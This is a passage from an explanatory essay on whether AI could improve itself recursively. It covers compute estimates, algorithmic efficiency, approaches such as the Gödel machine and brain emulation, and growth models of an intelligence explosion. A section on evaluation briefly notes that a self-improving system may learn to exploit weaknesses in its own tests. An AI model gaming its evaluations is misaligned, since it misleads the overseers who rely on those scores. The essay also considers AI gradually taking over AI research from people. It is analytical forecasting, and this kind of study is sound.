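Yudkowsky thought such estimates were predictably too high. A neuron can perform at most a couple of hundred steps in sequence per second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence per second. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast sequential one, so some tasks that take the brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little. Yudkowsky also estimated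 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. He was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind that used less computing power than a brain. For the same reason, he regarded a figure like 10^41 as an overestimate and thought it was wrong to treat it as equally likely to be too high or too low.

In the discussion that followed, Carl Shulman replied that computing power should come first in a forecast because it has changed the most. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI research had grown by only a few, and he thought several kinds of evidence showed that hardware had contributed more to progress. Other readers thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, read Moravec as expecting large effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030,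 a forecast that has held up fairly well.

Yudkowsky is right about what the figures measure. The brain shows that at least one design works at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, if that estimate is correct, but not that other designs need as much or that anyone with that much computing power can build a working system. Carlsmith said the same of his own estimate. But Shulman's point also holds, because computing power could be a poor guide to the exact date and still explain why methods that failed in 1990 succeeded in 2020.

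### Real training runs

The largest training run on record is for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 and Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates for its predecessor, Grok 3, range from about 3 × 10^26 (in a copy of Epoch's data at *Power & grid demand*) to 4.6 × 10^26. Few developers have disclosed the size of their runs since early 2025, so some newer models may have used more compute.

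Grok 4's training used as much computation as 500 human lifetimes by Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, or five if a brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s. If one lifetime of computation were enough with present methods, AI developers would have built human-level AI several years ago. So either current networks learn much less from each operation than people do, or evolution's contribution to the brain is equivalent to a great deal of computation, and both are probably true.

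Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. The compute behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate closing the gap would take twenty years, but the money would run out long before then. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo reported that Cotra saw about a 50 per cent chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. That is 200 million times Grok 4's total, before any allowance for better methods.

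The machines for these runs have become very large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the following figures for November:

| Site | Main user | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 946 megawatts |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 megawatts |

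Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data center has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion to build, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. In practice, a training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of a chip's rated speed. At that rate, New Carlisle could perform a human lifetime's 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks, but it would need eleven trillion years to perform evolution's 10^41 FLOP.

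*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of the leading clusters had doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Epoch AI doubts that the leading laboratories can keep expanding their computing power this quickly for long. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and both grew at OpenAI's pace, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Spending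 on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and it would then have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

### Compute for experiments

Most of the computing that research takes happens outside the final training run. Before a laboratory commits months of a large cluster to one model, its researchers train many smaller ones to compare methods, data mixtures and settings. Most of these experiments fail or produce something that nobody uses.

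OpenAI is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's fleet grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve customers and half for research and training. In 2024 the research share was higher, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch reports the same pattern at other laboratories.

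OpenAI's fleet averaged about a million H100-equivalents during 2025. By a rough calculation, half of that fleet, running all year at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. One training run the size of Grok 4's would have used about a twelfth of that total.

The larger number may be more relevant for a self-improving system. A seed AI has to find out which design changes work, so it needs computing power for trials as well as for its next version. It could save some computing power by choosing its experiments better than people do. One of the main disputes about mathematical models of self-improvement is to what extent better research can make up for scarce computing power.

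### What better algorithms do to the requirement

According to the falling-line argument, the skill needed to build AI declines as computers improve. The computing power needed also declines as people learn more. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C FLOP to train today will take C / g^t FLOP in t years.

The usual estimate of g for language models is about 3. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months, which puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. The table applies several rates over four years to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that an H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour, which is close to the price implied by OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion in 2025.

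| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after four years | Cost of the run | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | $700 million | 40 years |
| 1.8 | 5 × 10^25 | $65 million | almost 4 years |
| 3 | 6 × 10^24 | $9 million | 6 months |
| 6 | 4 × 10^23 | $500,000 | 11 days |

The same model would be a project for a well-funded company at a rate of 1.8, but for a university department at a rate of 6. Cotra assumed in 2020 that the requirement would halve only every two or three years, which would cut it by a factor of 2.5 to 4 over the same period.

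It isn't clear that one number can describe this progress. Christiano illustrated this with chess, using tests of old and new programs on the same machines. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have spent less than a thousandth of that budget. By that measure, hardware had contributed much more. But if the goal is to play as well as a program from 2015, software contributed far more, because the old programs hardly improve however much computing power they get.

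Language models may behave similarly. Some new methods save little computing power in a small network and a great deal in a large one, so a gain measured at the largest scale may overstate the gain for a group with a thousand chips. The studies also measure mostly how well a model predicts text, and efficiency at learning to do research may improve faster or more slowly. Estimates based on prices vary even more. Epoch AI found that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, but that decline reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies as well as better algorithms.

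As training gets cheaper, small groups can eventually repeat what a large laboratory did a few years earlier if the methods become public, but they would probably not get there first. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, then by the time a small group could afford today's largest run, the leaders would be using 625 times as much raw computing power and would have the same better algorithms. The table covers only one successful run, and a group that had to discover the methods itself would also need to pay for failed attempts.

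A small group can avoid much of this cost by downloading a finished model. Some companies publish their models' weights, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these models were only six or seven months behind the leading closed models on tests of cyber skills. Five companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but anyone with a few thousand dollars can rent chips to run such a model for a while. Using the model to produce a better successor would still require experiments, and a small group could afford far fewer of them than a large laboratory could.

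## The fields of knowledge required

Building an AI that could improve itself requires both a fast computer and knowledge of what program to run on it. People have proposed four main routes, each requiring different knowledge: designing a mind by hand, building a program that proves theorems about its own code, copying a human brain, and training a neural network. Only the last has produced the systems that AI laboratories use today.

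### Designing a mind by hand

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky assumed that the builders of a seed AI would have to understand a mind part by part. He compared the parts to organs. A body without a heart doesn't work slightly worse, it stops working, and he thought a mind without one of its main parts would fail in the same way. He arranged the parts in five levels, each of which depends on the one below:

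- Code is the ordinary programming at the bottom, which does the job that neurons do in a brain.
- Sensory modalities each handle one kind of input. Vision, for example, turns patches of light into edges, surfaces and objects.
- Concepts are patterns that the mind has drawn from experience and can use again, such as "triangular" or "light bulb".
- Thoughts combine concepts into something new, so that a person can picture a triangular light bulb without ever having seen one.
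- Deliberation strings thoughts together to explain, predict, plan or design.

Yudkowsky looked for the parts of intelligence in the human mind, the one working example. Neuroscience shows which parts the brain has, and cognitive psychology shows how people form concepts and where their reasoning goes wrong. He relied most on evolutionary psychology, which explains mental abilities by the problems they solved for our ancestors, because it suggests what each part is for. Face recognition shows why a designer might need all three fields. People who lose it through brain damage often lose other skills too, which suggests that the same tissue helps them acquire very fine visual expertise of any kind. A designer who left it out as a human peculiarity might remove something that every visual system needs.

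Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's early failure on oversimplification, which left programs with a single feature of the mind, such as logic.

His most original proposal was a sensory modality for code. When people look at a room, their visual system divides it into objects before they reason about it. A sense for code would do the same for a program, so an AI would notice two routines doing the same work as easily as a person notices two matching chairs. The human brain has no such sense to copy, so its builders would have to understand what sensory modalities do in general and then design a new one.

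"So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", an essay Yudkowsky wrote in the early 2000s, describes the qualifications he wanted, chiefly knowledge of cognitive science, evolutionary psychology, information theory and programming. He also wanted such exceptional ability that some readers concluded they could help only by giving money. In 2001 he had written that coding an AI would take continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team, so a few experts could not do the thinking and leave the rest to ordinary programmers. Michael Wilson, a member of a mailing list for would-be builders of seed AI, also imagined a small project. In a message that corwin (2005) copied to a second list in *Fwd*, he favoured a single theorist and doubted that a large team of programmers would add much.

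The post *Above-Average AI Scientists* argues that building a true general intelligence requires explaining every mental event by parts that are not themselves mental. It concludes that someone who believes in irreducibly mental things, such as spirits, probably lacks the necessary expertise on cognition.

By 2006 Yudkowsky had become less sure of the theory behind the list. He no longer wanted to call intelligence "complex" unless he knew specifically how, since the word gave no idea what to expect. He still thought that calling it complex had been a useful mistake, because it led him to study many more subjects than he would have if he had believed intelligence was simple. That is a good reason to read widely, but it weakens the list as evidence, since the list may be long only because nobody yet knows which subjects the problem needs.

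### Proving each improvement

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program whose builders would need hardly any psychology. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, and it works as follows:

1. The builders write a set of axioms, which are statements the machine may take for granted. These describe its hardware, its complete program, what the builders know about its surroundings, and its goal. The goal takes the form of expected utility, the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining life, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.
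2. The machine starts work with whatever method the builders gave it. Meanwhile, another part of the program searches for proofs.
3. The search looks for one kind of theorem: that a particular rewrite, made now, gives higher expected utility than keeping the present program and searching further.
4. When the search finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

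Suppose the machine has ten hours left and completes 100 tasks an hour. A rewrite would take one hour to install and raise the rate to 150 tasks an hour. Switching now would give 9 × 150 = 1,350 tasks, against 1,000 with the old program. But further searching might find a better rewrite, so the machine must also compare 1,350 with the value of waiting. If it can prove from the axioms that waiting would give at most 1,300 tasks on average, it switches. This comparison keeps the machine from taking a small gain that would prevent a larger one later. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite it makes is optimal, provided the axioms are true.

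The builders would need to know mathematical logic, probability theory, and the theory of computation, which covers how to search through possible proofs efficiently. They would also need an exact formal description of the machine and its surroundings.

No practical version followed. One difficulty is the number of possible proofs. If each line could be any of ten statements, there are 10^100 possible proofs of a hundred lines. This difficulty has shrunk because AI systems have become good at finding proofs. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check.

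The axioms are a harder problem. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether training a language model on more mathematics would make it better at programming. The answer depends on the training text, on how that text changes billions of weights, and on the tasks customers will give the model. Nobody can state all that as axioms, so researchers train a model and test it.

Genewein and colleagues point out that the machine requires complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit it. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine would therefore miss some useful rewrites. This seems less serious than the problem with the axioms, since a machine that missed half the possible improvements could still make the rest. Later systems mostly do not require proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine,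 for example, tests changes to its code and keeps those that perform well.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would rely on a very detailed copy of something intelligent instead of a theory of intelligence. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the late-2000s forecasting website The Uncertain Future, describes programmers who copy features of the brain into software without needing to understand in detail how the result works.

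The usual plan for emulating a brain is to preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images and finds its synapses. A computer simulates the whole network, using a model of how each type of neuron responds to signals. The work requires tissue chemistry, microscopy, image analysis and a great deal of cellular neuroscience, but it wouldn't require a theory of what concepts are.

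In 2024, neuroscientists using methods like these published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't directly show how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with experience. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small roundworm in 1986, and decades later they were still trying to build a simulation that behaved like the worm.

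Nobody knows how much detail a copy of a brain would need. The Uncertain Future allows for anything from the hardware of its day to a computer a billion times faster than the best supercomputer. It also warns that the hardware and knowledge requirements are linked. A copy that must reproduce individual neurons will need both more computing power and better scanning than a coarse one. A forecast therefore shouldn't combine a low estimate for one requirement with a high estimate for the other. Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is for a computer that does what the brain does by any method, and a faithful copy could need far more.

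A brain emulation would not automatically be a seed AI, because the copied person would know no more about their own neurons than the original did. But the builders could copy a skilled AI researcher, whose knowledge would come with the brain. Many fast copies of that researcher could try out changes on one another's software, which nobody can do with living neurons.

### Training a network

The Uncertain Future divides AI into copies of the brain and systems that people design from a theory of intelligence, and predicts that the first human-level AI will come mainly from one approach or the other. Today's neural networks fit neither description. They borrow a few ideas from the brain but don't copy its layout, and nobody had a theory of intelligence to guide their design.

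The best-known explanation for their success is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton thought that AI researchers kept making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helped at first, but then progress slowed, and a simpler method with far more computing power overtook the program. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human ideas of good play. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Search and learning were the two methods that seemed to keep benefiting from more computing power.

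In *where the bitter lesson ends*, the programmer George Hotz (writing as geohot, 2024) applies the idea to self-driving cars. Human DNA contains nothing about traffic cones, and people learn about them by seeing them, so he thinks a driving program's code shouldn't mention them either.

Sutton and Yudkowsky both thought the contents of a mind were enormously complicated and that researchers had looked too hard for simple accounts of them. But Yudkowsky concluded that people should study the complications and design for them, while Sutton wanted people to build only the methods that can find those complications.

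Those methods still took a lot of knowledge, but it was mostly knowledge about computers, numbers and data:

| Field | The problem it solves | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | How to change billions of weights so that errors fall | If each change is too large, the network's errors grow. If it is too small, training wastes months. |
| Statistics | Whether a network has learned a pattern or memorised its examples | Engineers test it on text that they kept out of training. |
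| Distributed computing | How to make thousands of chips train one network | The chips share out the work, combine their results at every step, and restart from a saved copy when one of them fails. |
| Data engineering | What the network should learn from | Engineers delete duplicates and junk, and add practice problems whose answers a program can check. |
| Chip engineering | How to do the arithmetic quickly and cheaply | Designers put memory close to the processors, because moving numbers can take longer than multiplying them. |

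A person could be expert in all five and have no idea how people think.

The older lists described what people would need to know to write a mind themselves. Training now does most of that work, so an engineer can train a language model without knowing neuroscience or psychology. Both fields did contribute to the methods. The layout of early image networks came partly from studies of the visual cortex, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on research into how animals learn.

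In a 2006 exchange with Eric Baum, Yudkowsky wrote that early AI researchers had tried to write down how to be a scientist as a set of rules, and that the resulting programs weren't scientists. He compared such rules to levers on a vast machine, the human brain. Advice to try to disprove your own theories may help a person, but it has no effect when carved on a rock. He was right about rules, but he and others had missed that training builds the machinery from human writing, rather than treating the writing as instructions for a machine that already exists, as in the earlier example of a network that learns to track chess pieces. Networks trained on huge amounts of code also seem to have acquired something like Yudkowsky's sense for code, though nobody designed it.

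This success doesn't prove that a theory of intelligence is useless. Sutton generalised from a handful of fields, most of which had a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. People also still choose the network and decide what to reward. Hotz asks why anyone should stop there, since evolution was also a search, and a programmer could in principle evolve the driver or even life itself. One reason is that repeating evolution would take an enormous amount of computing power by current estimates, and knowledge that people build in can reduce the amount needed.

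A seed AI with no theory of how it works could still improve itself by trial and error, as human researchers have improved neural networks. But each trial would use computing power, and a good theory would rule out many bad ideas in advance. *Constructability* proposes a return to something like the hand-designed mind, with language models as the designers. They would write a more capable successor in plain code that people could read, and developers would no longer depend on deep learning. If that worked, the understanding Yudkowsky wanted would matter again, but a machine might supply most of it.

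### What may still be missing

According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that today's methods are not enough for human-level AI, though many expect to extend them rather than replace them. Some critics think the gap is much wider. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea of AIs producing better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The article covered a September 2026 preprint in which researchers in China sorted self-improving systems into five levels. People lead the work at the lower levels. At the higher levels, the AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves its own method of improvement.

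Bentley pointed out that programs have been refining themselves through feedback for decades. In his view, the hard part is getting an AI to do the research that would produce a more powerful successor, without relying on human expertise or on hardware that people provide. He argued that recursive self-improvement is impossible unless a system can also improve its training and its hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

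The condition about hardware seems too strict. Human researchers have made large gains in efficiency on existing chips, so an AI that could improve only training methods might still go through several rounds, even if it then ran out of improvements. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, described the five levels to Live Science as more gradual. People would hand over responsibility bit by bit, so there might never be an obvious last model that humans built. On that view, an AI could take over the training work long before anyone trusted it with a chip factory.

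Bentley's point about research is harder to answer, because a researcher has to choose what to work on. Suppose a team has 200 ideas, four of which would work, and enough computing power to test twenty. If it picks at random, it will find 0.4 good ideas on average. If it can first recognise and discard 150 of the bad ones, testing twenty of the remaining fifty will find 1.6 on average. Good judgement therefore helps this team as much as four times the computing power would. Such judgement is also hard to train into a model, because research results take so long to arrive.

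One of Genewein's co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, suspects a deeper limit, which the report calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts people have already formed, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. The report describes a thought experiment in which a model is trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the science known before Newton. This model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity. The comparison is a little unfair, because no single person of that period could have done so either. New proofs by AI systems don't refute the hypothesis, since mathematicians had already supplied most of the concepts.

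A seed AI may not need to cross this barrier for some time. The same report attributes most of the past gains in training efficiency to many small changes, and only a minority to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An AI that was good at small changes could therefore reproduce much of the recent progress. It would struggle if those changes ran out and the next step required a new kind of idea.

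Current models also learn little from their work once training is over, because their weights stay fixed. A model that spends a week finding out why an experiment failed can write notes, but it does not gain skill as a person would. Continuing to train it on each new task can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning the new task overwrites weights that an old one needed. Many researchers regard learning after deployment as one of the main abilities AI still lacks. Human-level AI may well require it, but a self-improving laboratory could work around its absence. Developers can train each new model on the programs, proofs and records of successful work that earlier models leave behind, which Genewein and colleagues compare to the growth of human culture. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at chess and Go in a similar way, by learning from games it had played against itself. Each round of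 this process takes longer than learning on the job.

AlphaZero had the advantage that the rules of a game determine who has won. An AI that changes its own design needs another way to tell whether the new version is better, and tests are unreliable when the gains are small. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly. On a test of 500 questions, its score will typically be off by about two percentage points by chance. If a system tries 100 worthless changes, testing each on a fresh set of 500 questions, the best will on average score about 75 per cent. A system that kept this version would record a gain of five points without having improved. It could catch the error by testing the winner again, but distinguishing two models whose true scores differ by one point would take about 17,000 new questions for each.

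More questions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A system may also learn to exploit weaknesses in its tests, which the September preprint describes as an obstacle too. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem, meaning that nobody has a quick, reliable measure of general intelligence that would still work above the human level, where people can't easily check the answers. They think self-improvement might stall or even go backwards without one. AI can help to write and mark tests, but then its own errors may affect both the work and the marks. For some changes, it might be enough for a system to prove that a patch to a critical component preserves certain properties, which is far easier than proving that the patch makes the system more intelligent overall.

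Some questions require tests outside the computer. Chemical reactions take a certain time however fast an AI can think, and simulations of living things or the weather become inaccurate over long periods. Better AI chips also have to be manufactured. These delays matter a great deal for a system that must improve its hardware or discover new physics, and Bentley's demand for real-world testing is reasonable there. They matter much less for training methods, because researchers can test a new one entirely on computers. An AI would still have to wait for those experiments to finish, and they have tended to grow along with the models.

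## Mathematical models of when self-improvement sustains itself

An AI that learns from its own experiments may gain less from each round than from the one before, until progress is too slow to matter. Researchers use mathematical models to try to work out when this would happen and when the rounds would speed up instead. These models grew out of the older question of whether a mind above some level of ability can improve itself without limit.

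### Is there a threshold?

I. J. Good thought a machine that surpassed people at designing machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, pointed out a gap in such reasoning. If people are just clever enough to build an AI as clever as themselves, that AI could build another at the same level, and so on forever, without any of them being cleverer than the first. Faster chips would shorten the work but might not change what such a mind could eventually understand.

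Hall used the word "universality" for the ability to improve without limit, and asked whether any mind has it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create a chimp-level AI, and the learning programs of the previous fifty years had all stopped improving at a disappointing level. But Hall saw no upper limit to what the scientific community can learn, because when individual scientists die or become set in their ways, others replace and correct them. He concluded that the average person may be just below the threshold for universality, and that unlimited self-improvement would take a community of AIs, each as good as a research scientist.

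Hall expected this to make any takeoff slower, partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That guess was wrong, since programming has become one of the things AI does best. A community is also easy to create once one good AI exists, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies. But copies of one model probably share its blind spots, and Hall's argument relied on scientists having different biases, a few of which turn out to be right.

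*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects arguments that self-improvement must run into limits. Some are correct but have little practical importance. For example, physics limits how fast any computer can run, and no player can improve on perfect play in checkers.

Matt Mahoney proved that if a program keeps rewriting itself and receives no information from outside, its nth version contains only about log(n) more information than its first. Anyone who has version 1 can recreate version 1,000,000 by running the program and counting the rewrites. A complete description of version 1,000,000 therefore needs only version 1 and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write down.

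This limits the information a sealed program can gain much more than it limits the program's abilities. A program like AlphaZero can become very strong at chess by playing against itself, although it gains almost no information by Mahoney's measure. An AI laboratory also isn't sealed, because its experiments and customers constantly supply new information.

Yampolskiy also argued that if a program can build a successor that solves some problem, it can already solve that problem by building the successor. That is true if time doesn't matter, but saving time is most of what makes an improvement useful. His argument about self-understanding is stronger: a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and as an AI improved, the difficulty of understanding it might grow faster than its ability to understand. Trial and error gets around part of this difficulty, as it has for human researchers.

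None of these arguments gives a rate. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much extra capacity for intellectual work a system gets back when it invests such work in improving itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

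- With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose that w units of work bring a gain of only log(w). Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units bring a gain of 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the total to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- With k slightly above 1, growth is steady, as it has been in the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate as it takes over more of the work.
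- With k well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delay matters for AI too, because a system that improves itself by changing its software gets the benefit much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate k for an AI as exactly as Fermi had for his reactor, because nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium.

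### The basic growth model

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to study how research drives economic growth. Let A be software efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

(dA/dt)/A = c L^a A^(-b)

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures the return to added labour. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If a is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the growth rate for a team of fixed size halves when efficiency doubles.

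For growth to stay constant, L^a must rise as fast as A^b, so efficiency (A) grows a/b times as fast as labour (L). The ratio a/b is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A in the equation, and adjusting the constant, gives

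(dA/dt)/A = c A^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, or equivalently if r exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress speeds up. If a is less than b, progress slows down. If a equals b, efficiency grows exponentially.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long. Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. With a = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. With a = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last.

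| a (with b = 1) | Tenth doubling takes | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39 months | 15 years | 136 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

Setting a to 1.2 is generous, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Jones's version of the equation doesn't allow a to exceed 1. But r can still be 1.2 with a lower a if ideas get harder to find more slowly. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the equation reaches infinity after about 90 months. So r shows whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between a and b.

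Improvement can continue even when r is below 1. With a = 0.7, the AI keeps improving forever without human help, but more and more slowly. A seed AI could therefore be capable of open-ended self-improvement without causing an intelligence explosion.

### Why the curve never reaches infinity

Few people who use these equations expect infinite efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studied what would prevent it. In the basic model, every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next one, but in a laboratory somebody has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and test that system before it can contribute to further research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

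If every generation takes at least a month, 46 months contain at most 46 generations. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency is still finite at the end, however large the gains are. It could become infinite only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough for their total to stay finite. Generations of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all fit into one year. Generations of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite, so they would not fit into any finite period.

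The generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes, is easy to confuse with the doubling time. If every round takes six months and the first three multiply efficiency by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks, while the generation time stays the same. If this pattern continues, efficiency grows faster than exponentially but is still finite on every date. Ord thinks an explosion is more likely to take this form than to head towards infinity at a finite date.

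He doubts that generation times can fall anywhere near zero. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. An agent can change the program around its own model within seconds, but such changes would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore considers the following sequence plausible:

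1. Progress is exponential at the pace of human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The loops can't get any shorter, and progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Progress levels off as the system approaches a limit, such as what its chips, its training data or its basic design allow.

Nothing in this sequence makes the process slow enough to be safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of human progress every year.

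Ord also noted that the basic model includes growth in the number of researchers but not in their intelligence. In that respect it may underestimate what would happen, because an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r and the dispute about compute

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published the best-known estimates of r in a 2025 report, "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" They estimated from past software progress that r was a little above 1, but the evidence was weak enough that r could easily be lower.

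*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, which works when growth is steady. The paper assumes that efficiency triples each year. The number of staff at leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips had each also roughly tripled each year, so r came out at 1. This result is very uncertain, because estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole development process, which would put r anywhere between 0.4 and 2.1.

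The value of r also depends on what counts as research input. In the past, laboratories increased their researchers and their computing power for experiments at the same time. An AI that multiplied research labour on existing chips would increase only the labour. If the two inputs contribute equally, so that research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute, doubling labour alone raises effort by only 41 per cent. An r of 1 for both inputs together then becomes 0.5 for labour alone.

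The true effect could be smaller or larger than in this example. If labour and compute are good substitutes, additional researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments better, running them on smaller models and catching mistakes before they waste a run. If the two are complements, like drivers and lorries, beyond some point additional researchers can only wait for results, a limit called the compute bottleneck.

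In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research by studying how AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. Labour seemed able to replace compute easily when they measured experimental compute in the ordinary way, but hardly at all when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. The first result supports a fast software explosion on existing chips, and the second makes one very unlikely. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

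Compute may be a bottleneck in a second way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect without more compute, so an AI that had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would soon stop becoming more capable.

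They also give a reason to doubt this conclusion. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies were planning large runs. An AI with a fixed amount of compute would have good reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as growth in AI capabilities that speeds up without any increase in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Today's rapid progress doesn't qualify on its own, because companies keep adding chips and staff. To test whether the self-improvement loop could speed up without these additions, they break it into three links and multiply their strengths. They measure each link's strength as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

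- The first link runs from research effort to software efficiency. Its strength is r, which they put at 1.
- The second runs from efficiency to capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
- The third runs from capability back to research effort. It is the hardest to measure, and there is almost no evidence on it.

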